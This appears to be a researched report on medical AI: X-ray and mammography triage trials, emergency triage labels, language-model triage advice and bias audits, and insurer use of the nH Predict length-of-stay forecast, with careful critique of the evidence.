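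The median report in this hospital's usual service took only an hour, so faster reading alone can't explain the 31 days saved by the immediate service. The researchers think patients were diagnosed sooner because they had their CT scans quickly. The trial had only 49 cancers, and its main outcome was not the one originally planned, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, patients here were diagnosed much sooner when reports came about an hour faster, while in LungIMPACT reports came 13 hours faster with no clear gain in time to diagnosis.

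### What LungIMPACT can and can't show

The trial gives good evidence about the effect of moving suspicious X-rays up the list without changing anything else. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use AI to prioritize chest X-rays from family doctors in this setting. They also want hospitals to redesign what happens after an alert. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* quotes their suggestion that a person should check each flagged X-ray immediately and start further tests if the abnormality is real.

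LungIMPACT left each hospital's usual care in place, so it can't show what AI priority would do if hospitals reserved CT slots for the patients the AI flagged. It also doesn't settle whether priority helps people with a collapsed lung or a stroke, whose doctors may be able to act within minutes of a report.

Even the 13-hour gain may overstate what the departments achieved. Reports took one to two days, so X-rays from "on" and "off" days probably sat in the same queue. If staff read Tuesday's flagged X-rays before Monday's unflagged ones, part of the "on" group's gain would come from delaying the "off" group. A department that used the software every day might then gain less than 13 hours.

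Because radiologists had the AI's findings in both groups, the trial also can't show whether the software helps them spot cancers. Its records suggest that accuracy could matter more than speed. Among patients who had cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the AI and the radiologist both judged the X-ray abnormal, and 106 days in the 53 cases where the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report identified no abnormality. Some of the unreported cancers may have been harder to see or slower to cause symptoms, so a correct report might not have saved the full 68 days, but the possible gain is still far larger than half a day.

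However, radiologists couldn't follow the AI in every case. It disagreed with their reports on 28,261 X-rays, about 30% of the total, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in only 24% of those. Sending everyone with a disputed X-ray for a CT scan would have more than tripled the number of scans at hospitals that were already short of CT slots.

### A study that measured only reporting speed

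A study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore looks far more impressive when judged by turnaround alone. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. Four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays again, using an AI-ordered list and a tool that drafted reports. Mean turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82.

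The reordering can't explain most of this fall. Turnaround for normal X-rays also dropped, from 826 minutes to 88, although the AI put them last. The drafting tool helped by cutting the median time spent on each report from 2 minutes to about half a minute. The researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the reordering, because they introduced both together.

They also measured time from the start of a radiologist's reading session, not from when the patient had the X-ray, and they caution that the result doesn't measure how long patients waited. The study couldn't have shown a benefit to these patients because radiologists had already reported their X-rays in the first session. Sridharan and colleagues say future work should test whether faster reporting improves patients' health. LungIMPACT, which appeared while their paper was under review, gives a reason to doubt that it will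 automatically.

### Saving work without missing more cancers

Researchers can test an efficiency measure against something patients care about. The MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 to decide whether it needed both readers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

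Using AI in mammography screening cut the number of readings by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Screening also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. A second reader might also have caught dangerous cancers that a single reader missed.

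The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, and which tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with the usual two readers, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

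Before looking at the results, the researchers decided to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, so the method narrowly passed. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the interval also includes zero change. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* went beyond this result by announcing "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers compared with 93.

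Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with no increase in false alarms. The rise was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, those extra cancers alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Because sensitivity can improve even when no woman avoids an interval cancer, the interval cancer rate is the more useful check.

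Interval cancers are still a proxy for the outcomes that matter most, which are deaths and harsh treatment. But they are a much closer proxy than the number of readings, and they were the outcome most likely to get worse if the single readers were missing dangerous tumors. England has now begun a larger trial of AI in breast screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

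## What do emergency triage models count as urgent?

X-ray triage software looks for a short list of findings that radiologists agree are dangerous. An emergency triage nurse has to rank every patient, from a child with an earache to a man having a heart attack, so the nurse needs a definition of urgency that covers them all. In most American hospitals, that definition depends partly on how many kinds of tests and treatments the nurse expects the patient to use. Triage models learn from other substitutes for urgency, such as whether past patients were admitted to the hospital.

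### The Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level scale owned by the Emergency Nurses Association. The association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) says that 94% of US emergency departments use it.

| Level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Has stopped breathing |
| 2 | High-risk condition, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Chest pain that may be a heart attack |
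| 3 | Stable, will probably need two or more resources | Stomach pain that calls for blood tests and a CT scan |
| 4 | Stable, will probably need one resource | Sore throat that calls for a strep test |
| 5 | Stable, will probably need no resources | Earache |

A resource is a type of test or treatment. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for counting them. Laboratory tests count as one resource however many the patient has, and so do X-rays. CT scans, intravenous fluids and injected medicines also count, but tablets, splints, crutches and simple wound care don't. The man with the sprained wrist needs an X-ray and a splint, so he needs one resource and goes in level 4. The nurse also checks vital signs, such as heart rate, and can move a patient to a more urgent level if the signs look dangerous.

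Levels 1 and 2 depend on how much danger the patient is in, while the other three levels depend on expected resource use. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) notes that the lower levels take only limited account of the risk of a bad outcome. The same illness can also get a different level if its treatment changes. For example, if a hospital starts giving an antibiotic as a tablet instead of an injection, a patient who needs only that antibiotic drops from level 4 to level 5.

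Counting resources lets staff send patients who need little to a fast-track area and treat them without using a bed. People who need many tests are also often sicker. The scale seems to identify the least urgent patients fairly well. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a comparison of three triage systems in which 0.8% of patients in the ESI's least urgent category died in hospital. The figure was 6.3% for the Manchester Triage System and 12.4% for a Dutch standard.

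The ESI does less well at separating the patients in the middle. Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California and found that nurses had put 61% of patients in level 3. The researchers compared each patient's level with the care the patient later received. By that standard, nurses had under-triaged 3.3% of patients, over-triaged 28.9%, and identified only 66% of the critically ill.

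The over-triage figure partly reflects the resource count. Sax and colleagues classed a visit as over-triage if a level 2 patient used fewer than two resources. If a single test ruled out the emergency a nurse had suspected, the nurse's level 2 rating counted as an error, even if it was the right decision at the time.

According to the handbook, nurses in crowded departments have also tended to choose a level based on the available beds instead of the patient's condition. To discourage this, the 2023 edition removed two questions from the level 2 decision. If nurses give level 3 to level 2 patients because no bed is free, the records understate how many urgent patients are waiting, and managers lose the evidence they need to ask for more beds.

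### What the labels leave out

Developers of triage models usually choose a label that the hospital records during or after the visit.

| Label | Urgent patients it can miss |
|---|---|
| Hospital admission | People who recover after quick treatment and go home |
| Intensive care or death in hospital | People whom staff treat before they get that sick |
| Emergency surgery | People who urgently need medicine, not an operation |
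| Nurse's triage level | People whom nurses under-triaged |

A woman with a severe asthma attack may need treatment within minutes but be able to go home three hours later. A man with a broken hip will certainly need a hospital bed, but he can wait a little longer. A model that predicts admission perfectly will rank the man first. Admission also depends on circumstances other than illness. A patient who lives alone might get a bed when an equally sick patient with family at home would not.

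Admission is still a good label for planning beds. In a study by Nover and colleagues (2025, summarized by epocrates), a model predicted admissions with 85.4% accuracy across 46,912 visits, compared with 81.6% for nurses. That result doesn't show that the model was better at identifying which patients a doctor should see first.

Admission to intensive care is a closer measure of danger, but it also depends on treatment, because patients who avoid it thanks to early care look less urgent in the record than they were.

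None of the first three labels reliably records a doctor's mistake. Suppose Peter has chest pain, and a doctor mistakes his heart attack for indigestion and sends him home, where he dies that night. He wasn't admitted, had no intensive care or surgery, and didn't die in hospital, so a model will learn that patients like Peter can wait. Sax and colleagues' method for checking triage has the same weakness, because it relies on the care patients received. Developers could find some of these cases by linking emergency records to death registers and to later visits at other hospitals.

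Pain is also hard to identify from records. Clinicians checked 200 charts against the automated definitions of Sax and colleagues and agreed with 96% of the results. The disagreements came from pain, psychosocial problems and other things that are hard to capture electronically.

Nurses' triage levels do take pain into account, but a model trained to copy them will also copy their errors. Those errors also make the levels a flawed standard for testing models. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a University of California study that compared a language model's assessments with nurses' ESI levels, using records of 251,000 visits. Such a comparison has the same label choice bias as the cost score, because it marks a model wrong for correctly spotting an emergency the nurse missed.

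### A triage tool in three departments

Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied an AI triage tool at three emergency departments in one American health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool works and analyzes its financial effects.

The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival. It predicts three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the probability of admission helps it choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. The tool therefore replaces the ESI's resource count with another proxy, the chance of admission. Nurses see the recommendation and an explanation within seconds,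 and can overrule it.

The study compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after, for a total of 174,648 visits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

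The number of patients in the two most urgent levels hardly changed, but over 12,000 more went into levels 4 and 5. The main change was that nurses put fewer stable patients in the crowded middle level and more in the levels that lead to fast-track care. After adjusting for other differences, Taylor and colleagues attributed about 16 minutes of the 19-minute fall in median stay to the tool.

Levin and colleagues also say that the shorter stays made room for the extra visits, which they put at 9.6%, but shorter stays seem to explain only part of that increase. In their own model of a full department, the total hours of care stay the same, so cutting the stay from 311 minutes to 292 would make room for only about 6.5% more patients. The pandemic may explain some of the rest. The first department adopted the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period began in November 2020, when many people were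 still avoiding hospitals.

Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Of that, $12.6 million was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs stay fixed when it sees more patients, but only $0.9 million was if every visit costs the same amount. A hospital that believes the first estimate has a strong reason to buy the tool even without evidence that patients do better. Some of the researchers work for the diagnostics company Danaher.

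The financial analysis doesn't measure patients' health. Levin and colleagues cite other research linking shorter stays to less illness, which is a fair reason for optimism. But a patient whom the tool wrongly sends to the fast track may also have a short stay. A better check would follow patients in levels 4 and 5 after they leave and count how many die or come back seriously ill within a few days.

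### Does a better ranking mean better care?

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of digital triage. It combines four that tested how well AI models predicted critical illness in adults, with an average AUC of 0.874. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who becomes critically ill than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. In each of the four studies, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of a conventional triage method.

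The review concludes that a high AUC does not establish that a model improves patient outcomes. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but it doesn't show where a hospital should set the cutoff between patients who go straight in and patients who wait. It also doesn't show whether nurses follow the model's advice or whether earlier treatment helps.

The underlying studies have weaknesses too. Ashour and colleagues judged only one of 14 studies of prediction models to have a low risk of bias. Hinson and colleagues also studied the tool that Taylor and colleagues tested, but Ashour and colleagues rated that study at serious risk of bias because it compared periods before and after adoption without a control group. Other changes over time could have produced the difference, and the same is true of the figures on patient flow.

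One trial did measure deaths. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage, the ESI or the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

That would be an enormous benefit, but the numbers are hard to believe. With 6,000 patients in each group, such a narrow interval implies roughly 500 deaths across both groups, or about one patient in 24. In the hospitals Sax and colleagues studied, only 1.3% of emergency patients went to intensive care. Another trial should confirm the result before hospitals rely on it.

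### How much risk justifies a visit?

Language models now give triage advice directly to the public, often about whether to go to an emergency department. Even a model that estimates risk perfectly needs a rule for turning that risk into advice.

Suppose the chance that a patient has an emergency is $p$. Count the harm of a needless visit as 1 and the harm of a missed emergency as $c$. If the patient stays home, the expected harm is $pc$. If the patient goes, it is $1-p$. Going is better when

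$$pc>1-p,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless visit, the patient should go when the risk is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a missed emergency is half as bad, the patient should go when the risk is above about 67%. Someone with a 30% risk should go in the first case and stay home in the second, although the medical facts are the same.

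The same arithmetic applies inside the hospital. Ashour and colleagues projected that AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, there are three to four extra false alarms for each avoided miss, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than three to four times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably agree that it is, but a high AUC can't show that.

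Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that no single value of $c$ is right everywhere. A crowded city hospital and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably choose different ones. But a language model's advice implies some value of $c$ even when nobody has chosen it.

### ChatGPT Health and its missed emergencies

Yamin and colleagues began with a result from Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), who had tested OpenAI's consumer health service, ChatGPT Health, on cases written by doctors. ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergencies to hospital. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

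The 48% figure comes from 64 emergency cases, which represent only four medical situations. The researchers made 16 versions of each situation, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. Four situations are enough to expose a dangerous failure, but too few to estimate how often the service misses emergencies among its real users.

Yamin and colleagues wanted to know whether such failures came from poor medical judgment or from a poor choice of $c$. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each with three amounts of reasoning. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another, then worked out which value of $c$ best explained the recommendations. For example, a model that refers everyone whose risk it estimates to be above 20% is acting as if $c$ were 4.

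On the clear-cut cases, the models ranked patients very well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99. When the prompt stated no priority, the implied cost ratios varied widely between models and with the amount of reasoning, but all gave more weight to avoiding missed emergencies than to avoiding needless visits. ChatGPT Health's results suggested the opposite priority. The reason for the difference is unclear because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the service's instructions and the tested version is no longer available.

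Telling a model how to weigh missed emergencies against needless visits often helped. The researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referring patients explains much of the under-triage. But a lower referral threshold normally catches more emergencies by also sending in more people who don't need to go. Needless referrals didn't rise, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's risk estimates should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, and suggest that ChatGPT Health's decisions may not follow any consistent value of $c$.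 Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

Stating $c$ in the prompt isn't always reliable either. The smallest models hardly responded to it without reasoning, and Anthropic's models moved in the right direction but not far enough. Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a patient whose risk a model puts at 9% may have a risk of 3% or 20%. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its value of $c$, have clinicians review a sample of local cases, and then find the model cut-off that works best on those cases.

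### When insurance changes the score

A model's estimate of urgency can also depend on facts that have little to do with illness. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to assign ESI levels to 352 children's emergency visits, then asked again after adding one phrase to each case, such as the family's insurance status. They instructed the models to ignore such details unless the details changed the clinical urgency.

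The researchers dropped one model because its answers were too unstable. Of the rest, a small model that they had trained further on triage cases was the most consistent. It changed the triage level it assigned 5.3% of the time, compared with 16% for the same model without that training and about 41% for two much larger models, one of them built for medicine.

Even the steadiest model changed its urgency level for 8.5% of children when a phrase was added stating that they had commercial insurance. The new level was usually less urgent, although people more often worry that a model will neglect the uninsured. Perhaps the model treats signs of a comfortable life as signs of health. But adding that a child's family spoke English also changed 6.3% of levels, so some of the insurance effect probably comes from adding any text at all.

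Arrival by ambulance changed the triage level assigned by the steadiest model for 10.5% of children and by the untrained version for 33%. These changes are harder to call bias, because paramedics may have called ahead for a good reason. But *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level. A model that treats an ambulance as a sign of severity could therefore favor White patients without using race.

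Mentioning that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend changed the steadiest model's answers more often than any other phrase. It made the model rate about 37 of the 352 children (10.5%) as less urgent. This is a mistake because a busy night doesn't make a child less sick. Nurses make a similar mistake when they choose a triage level to fit the available beds.

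## What happens when a predicted length of stay becomes a target?

Length of stay, like a nurse's triage level, depends partly on how many beds are free. It also depends on who is paying and whether anyone can look after the patient at home. A model trained on past stays therefore predicts when similar patients left, which may not be when they were well enough to leave. This difference does little harm if staff only use the forecast to plan ahead, but it matters much more if they use it to decide who gets help or when it stops.

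### A model that would have helped richer neighborhoods

At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals set out to predict how long each patient would stay. Managers wanted to give extra attention to patients who could soon go home, to prevent needless delays and free beds for others. Linda Nordling described the project in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* (2019), an article in Nature.

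The team began with clinical data, then added other information and found that zip code was one of the best predictors of length of stay. Patients from poor, mostly Black neighborhoods stayed longer than patients from richer, mostly white ones. If the hospital had acted on the forecasts, it would have moved help toward patients from the richer neighborhoods.

Irene lives alone and has no transport, so her predicted stay would probably have been long. Staff would have come to her late, although arranging a ride and a home visit might have let her leave days earlier. Even with an accurate forecast, staff could have ended up helping someone who was about to leave anyway.

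The data scientists caught the problem because they looked at which inputs improved the forecast and asked why an address should matter. If they had tested only for accuracy, they would have kept the zip code. Dropping it would not have fully solved the problem, since the rule would still have favored people with short predicted stays. The hospital needed to know how many days its help would take off each patient's stay.

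### What a nursing home stay records

The same weakness affects forecasts of post-acute care, which is the nursing, rehabilitation or home care that follows a hospital stay. Medicare, the US federal insurance program, pays for much of this care for people over 65. Members can choose traditional Medicare or a private Medicare Advantage plan. If they choose a private plan, the government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, and the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care.

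Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides medical care and therapy. The first 20 days are free to the patient, but a daily copayment starts on day 21 (Penn LDI, 2023). The copayment is now more than $200, so a patient who can't afford it has a strong reason to leave on day 20, even if she isn't ready to manage at home.

A nursing home can also have a financial reason to extend a stay. Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, pays less than private payers do, but according to UCLA Anderson Review, homes with empty beds are more willing to extend Medicaid patients' stays because a small profit is better than none. *Medicaid Overpays Nursing Homes by $1B Per Year, Study Suggests* (Skilled Nursing News, 2018) reported that the same research found no evidence that the longer stays improved health, and estimated the overspending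 at $5,480 per Medicaid stay.

Length of stay also varies with the type of insurance. Kumar, Rahman and colleagues (2018) studied patients with broken hips in *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes*. Those in Medicare Advantage spent an average of 25 days in a nursing facility, compared with 31 days for those in traditional Medicare, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Despite Shorter Stays, Medicare Advantage Improved Skilled Nursing Outcomes* (2018).

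Past stays can therefore be too short or too long, and a model trained on them can err in either direction. Suppose 100 patients with the same injury all need 30 days to recover, but 40 of them leave on day 20 because of the copayment. The average stay is 26 days, so the model predicts 26 for the next such patient. If an insurer then stops paying on day 26 and the developers retrain the model on the new records, the average falls to $0.6\times26+0.4\times20=23.6$ days. After another round it is about 22, although patients still need 30 days to recover.

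### How nH Predict works

The best-known forecast of this kind is nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a manager of post-acute care for insurers. Ross and Herman (2023) described its use in a series of articles for the health news site STAT, drawing on internal documents, court files and interviews with former employees.

A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software looks for similar people in a database of 6 million patients and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and the date it should end. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

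Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, founded naviHealth after buying a small company that had the algorithm. He thought too many patients were staying 20 days simply because Medicare's rules allowed it. "It was just like Pavlov's bell," he said on a podcast. His company offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital, in return for a share of the savings. UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the cost score, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. By 2023 naviHealth was working for UnitedHealth's insurance business, its competitor Humana and many regional plans, which together covered more than 15 million people.

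Staff run the algorithm while the patient is in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. Case managers, who are often nurses or therapists, follow the patient's progress and recommend whether payment should continue. A physician employed by naviHealth makes the final decision.

naviHealth hasn't published any study of the model's accuracy. It told Ross and Herman that the database includes the care of other Medicare Advantage members but wouldn't give further details. If it also includes patients whose payments naviHealth cut off, the forecasts could shorten themselves as in the example above. Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost score, raised a similar concern. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," he told the reporters, because it also reflects family support, the layout of the home and what the patient can afford.

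### From forecast to target

Several former employees said the forecast was useful but objected to how managers used it after Optum took over. Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

The target applied to the total days for a group of patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay up to 101. A long stay was acceptable if shorter ones made up for it. If the forecasts were right on average, a large enough group would meet the target without anyone leaving early.

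One case manager's list is small enough that its total can exceed the limit by chance. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, as one of those interviewed did, and each has a forecast of 17 days, for a total of 459. A 1% margin allows fewer than five extra days. If patients' real needs vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 days, the total has a standard deviation of about $5\times\sqrt{27}\approx26$ days. Even with an unbiased model, the case manager would go over the limit about 43% of the time with a 1% margin and about 30% of the time with a 3% margin.

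Over thousands of patients, random variation averages out, so a persistent gap between predicted and actual stays shows that the forecasts are wrong. But the company can see that gap only if it lets patients stay as long as they need. The next table compares an accurate forecast with one that is three days too short.

| Average days | Accurate forecast | Forecast too short |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 17 | 17 |
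| Time patients need | 17 | 20 |
| Stay without a target | 17 | 20 |
| Stay when staff meet the target | 17 | 17 |

Without a target, the second model is clearly wrong by three days, and its developers can correct it. Once staff meet the target, both models look perfectly accurate. Until then, the three extra days count against the case managers instead of the model. Comparing forecasts with actual stays is no longer a sound test of accuracy once managers tell staff to make the two match.

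The 2023 target also counted "short stays," including those that ended when the patient quickly went back to hospital. If a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days returns to hospital on day 3, the total falls by 14 days, and the case manager's figures improve even though the patient has had a serious setback. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, adding them made the new target easier to meet, and the change from 3% to 1% was less severe than it looks.

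A training document told staff how to respond when a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave. They were to explain that the forecast came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" But patients differ from the average, and a nurse who has just watched someone fail to stand up has information that a forecast made weeks earlier couldn't include.

### Does the forecast decide coverage?

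UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that the tool is a guide that helps families and caregivers prepare, and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to decide whether to end coverage. naviHealth said that the 1% target used company-wide data, and that managers didn't apply it to individual patients and never judged an employee on it alone. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the predictions "are estimates only." It also quotes naviHealth's website, where the company told insurers that its technology could significantly reduce the cost of unnecessary care.

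A physician makes the final decision, so the tool may literally decide nothing. But that physician relies on records and recommendations from case managers who have a length-of-stay target, and the predicted date determines when the review takes place. In 2021, employees complained internally that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one of the physicians wasn't necessarily reading everything the case managers wrote. The company said it was unaware of these complaints.

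The documents are strong evidence that the target existed. It is less certain how strictly managers enforced it, because the evidence for that comes from a handful of former employees. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included this target, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines.

Dolores Millam's case shows how a bad forecast could affect a patient. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted stay would have ended, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000. Her insurer and an outside reviewer both rejected her appeals before a judge ordered full payment.

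### What the Senate and the Inspector General found

In October 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published findings from the internal documents of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that automation caused the rise. CVS, under pressure to cut costs, had used AI to reduce spending on post-acute facilities. At Humana, refusals of long-term hospital care jumped after training sessions that emphasized denials, which suggests that instructing staff can have the same effect.

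The Inspector General of the US health department published two reports in June 2026 on prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before care begins. The 19 companies in the review insured about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in post-acute and long-term care. The first four columns of figures, from MedCity News (2026), are shares of requests that insurers refused in June 2024. The last column is the share of appealed refusals that all the insurers together reversed.

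| Type of care | UnitedHealth | Humana | CVS | Others | Reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 71% | 72% | 80% | 42% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 66% | 54% | 51% | 41% | 43% |

Insurers reversed some of their refusals on appeal, which shows that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. For inpatient rehabilitation, the share of appealed refusals reversed ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

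HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers refused requests for skilled nursing facilities less often, at a rate of 12%. naviHealth handled half of all requests and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients or providers appealed.

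These figures measure who could enter a facility, so they don't show the effect of a target for how long patients stay. Neither report's summary mentions nH Predict or any other algorithm. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had also used nH Predict to screen admission requests, but stopped in the summer of 2023, a year before the Inspector General's data.

Insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. An ordinary written rule may explain this difference, which is one of the clearest. Until November 2023, naviHealth barred front-line reviewers from approving most of these residents' requests and sent the requests to physicians instead. The company said these cases were more complex. It had dropped the rule by June 2024, but the gap across the industry was still large.

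### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

The families of Gene Lokken and another patient sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023), they allege that patients who appeal denials based on nH Predict win more than 90% of the time. The families treat this as the model's error rate, and the article's headline does the same.

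The 90% describes only the denials that people appealed. Let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appeal and $v$ the share of those appeals that succeed. Even if every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong can lie anywhere between

$$av\quad\text{and}\quad av+(1-a)$$

For nursing facility admissions in June 2024, $a$ was 0.18 and $v$ was 0.95, so between 17% and 99% of the refusals could have been wrong. The range is so wide because nobody reviewed the other 82% of refusals.

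People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent better records, or because fighting the appeal costs more than paying the claim. Some appeals wrongly uphold a denial, as when Millam lost two before she won.

Measuring the error rate for denials requires reviewing a sample that includes denials nobody appealed. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) reports that when the Inspector General did this for denials made in 2019, 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier federal report found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed. The two figures cover different years, but they show how much an error rate and a reversal rate can differ. Dinerstein warns against confusing the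 two rates but confuses them in a footnote that lists the 13% alongside an "error rate" of 80% taken from appeals.

nH Predict forecasts a number of days, and a physician decides whether to stop paying. Even a correct error rate for denials therefore wouldn't be the model's error rate. For example, the forecast could be ten days too short for a patient whose payments never stopped, and a count of denials would miss that error.

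A high reversal rate is still a serious problem for an insurer, because it means the insurer often abandons its decisions when asked to reconsider them. Winning an appeal also may not help the patient for long. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had directed her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that naviHealth could begin another review. naviHealth said it might issue another denial because an obstacle to the patient going home no longer existed, or because it disagreed with the reviewer.

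In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim depends largely on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families could win it without showing that any forecast was wrong. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the case had forced the company to hand over internal information by September 29, 2026. The court had not yet decided whether the families' allegations were true.

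### Less care and no more deaths

The best evidence for nH Predict is a peer-reviewed study that Dinerstein summarizes. It found that the algorithm reduced post-acute care by 13%, with no increase in deaths or hospital readmissions. Patients were about as likely as before to enter a nursing facility but stayed for less time. The share of stays longer than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%, which implies a drop from about 13% to under 6%.

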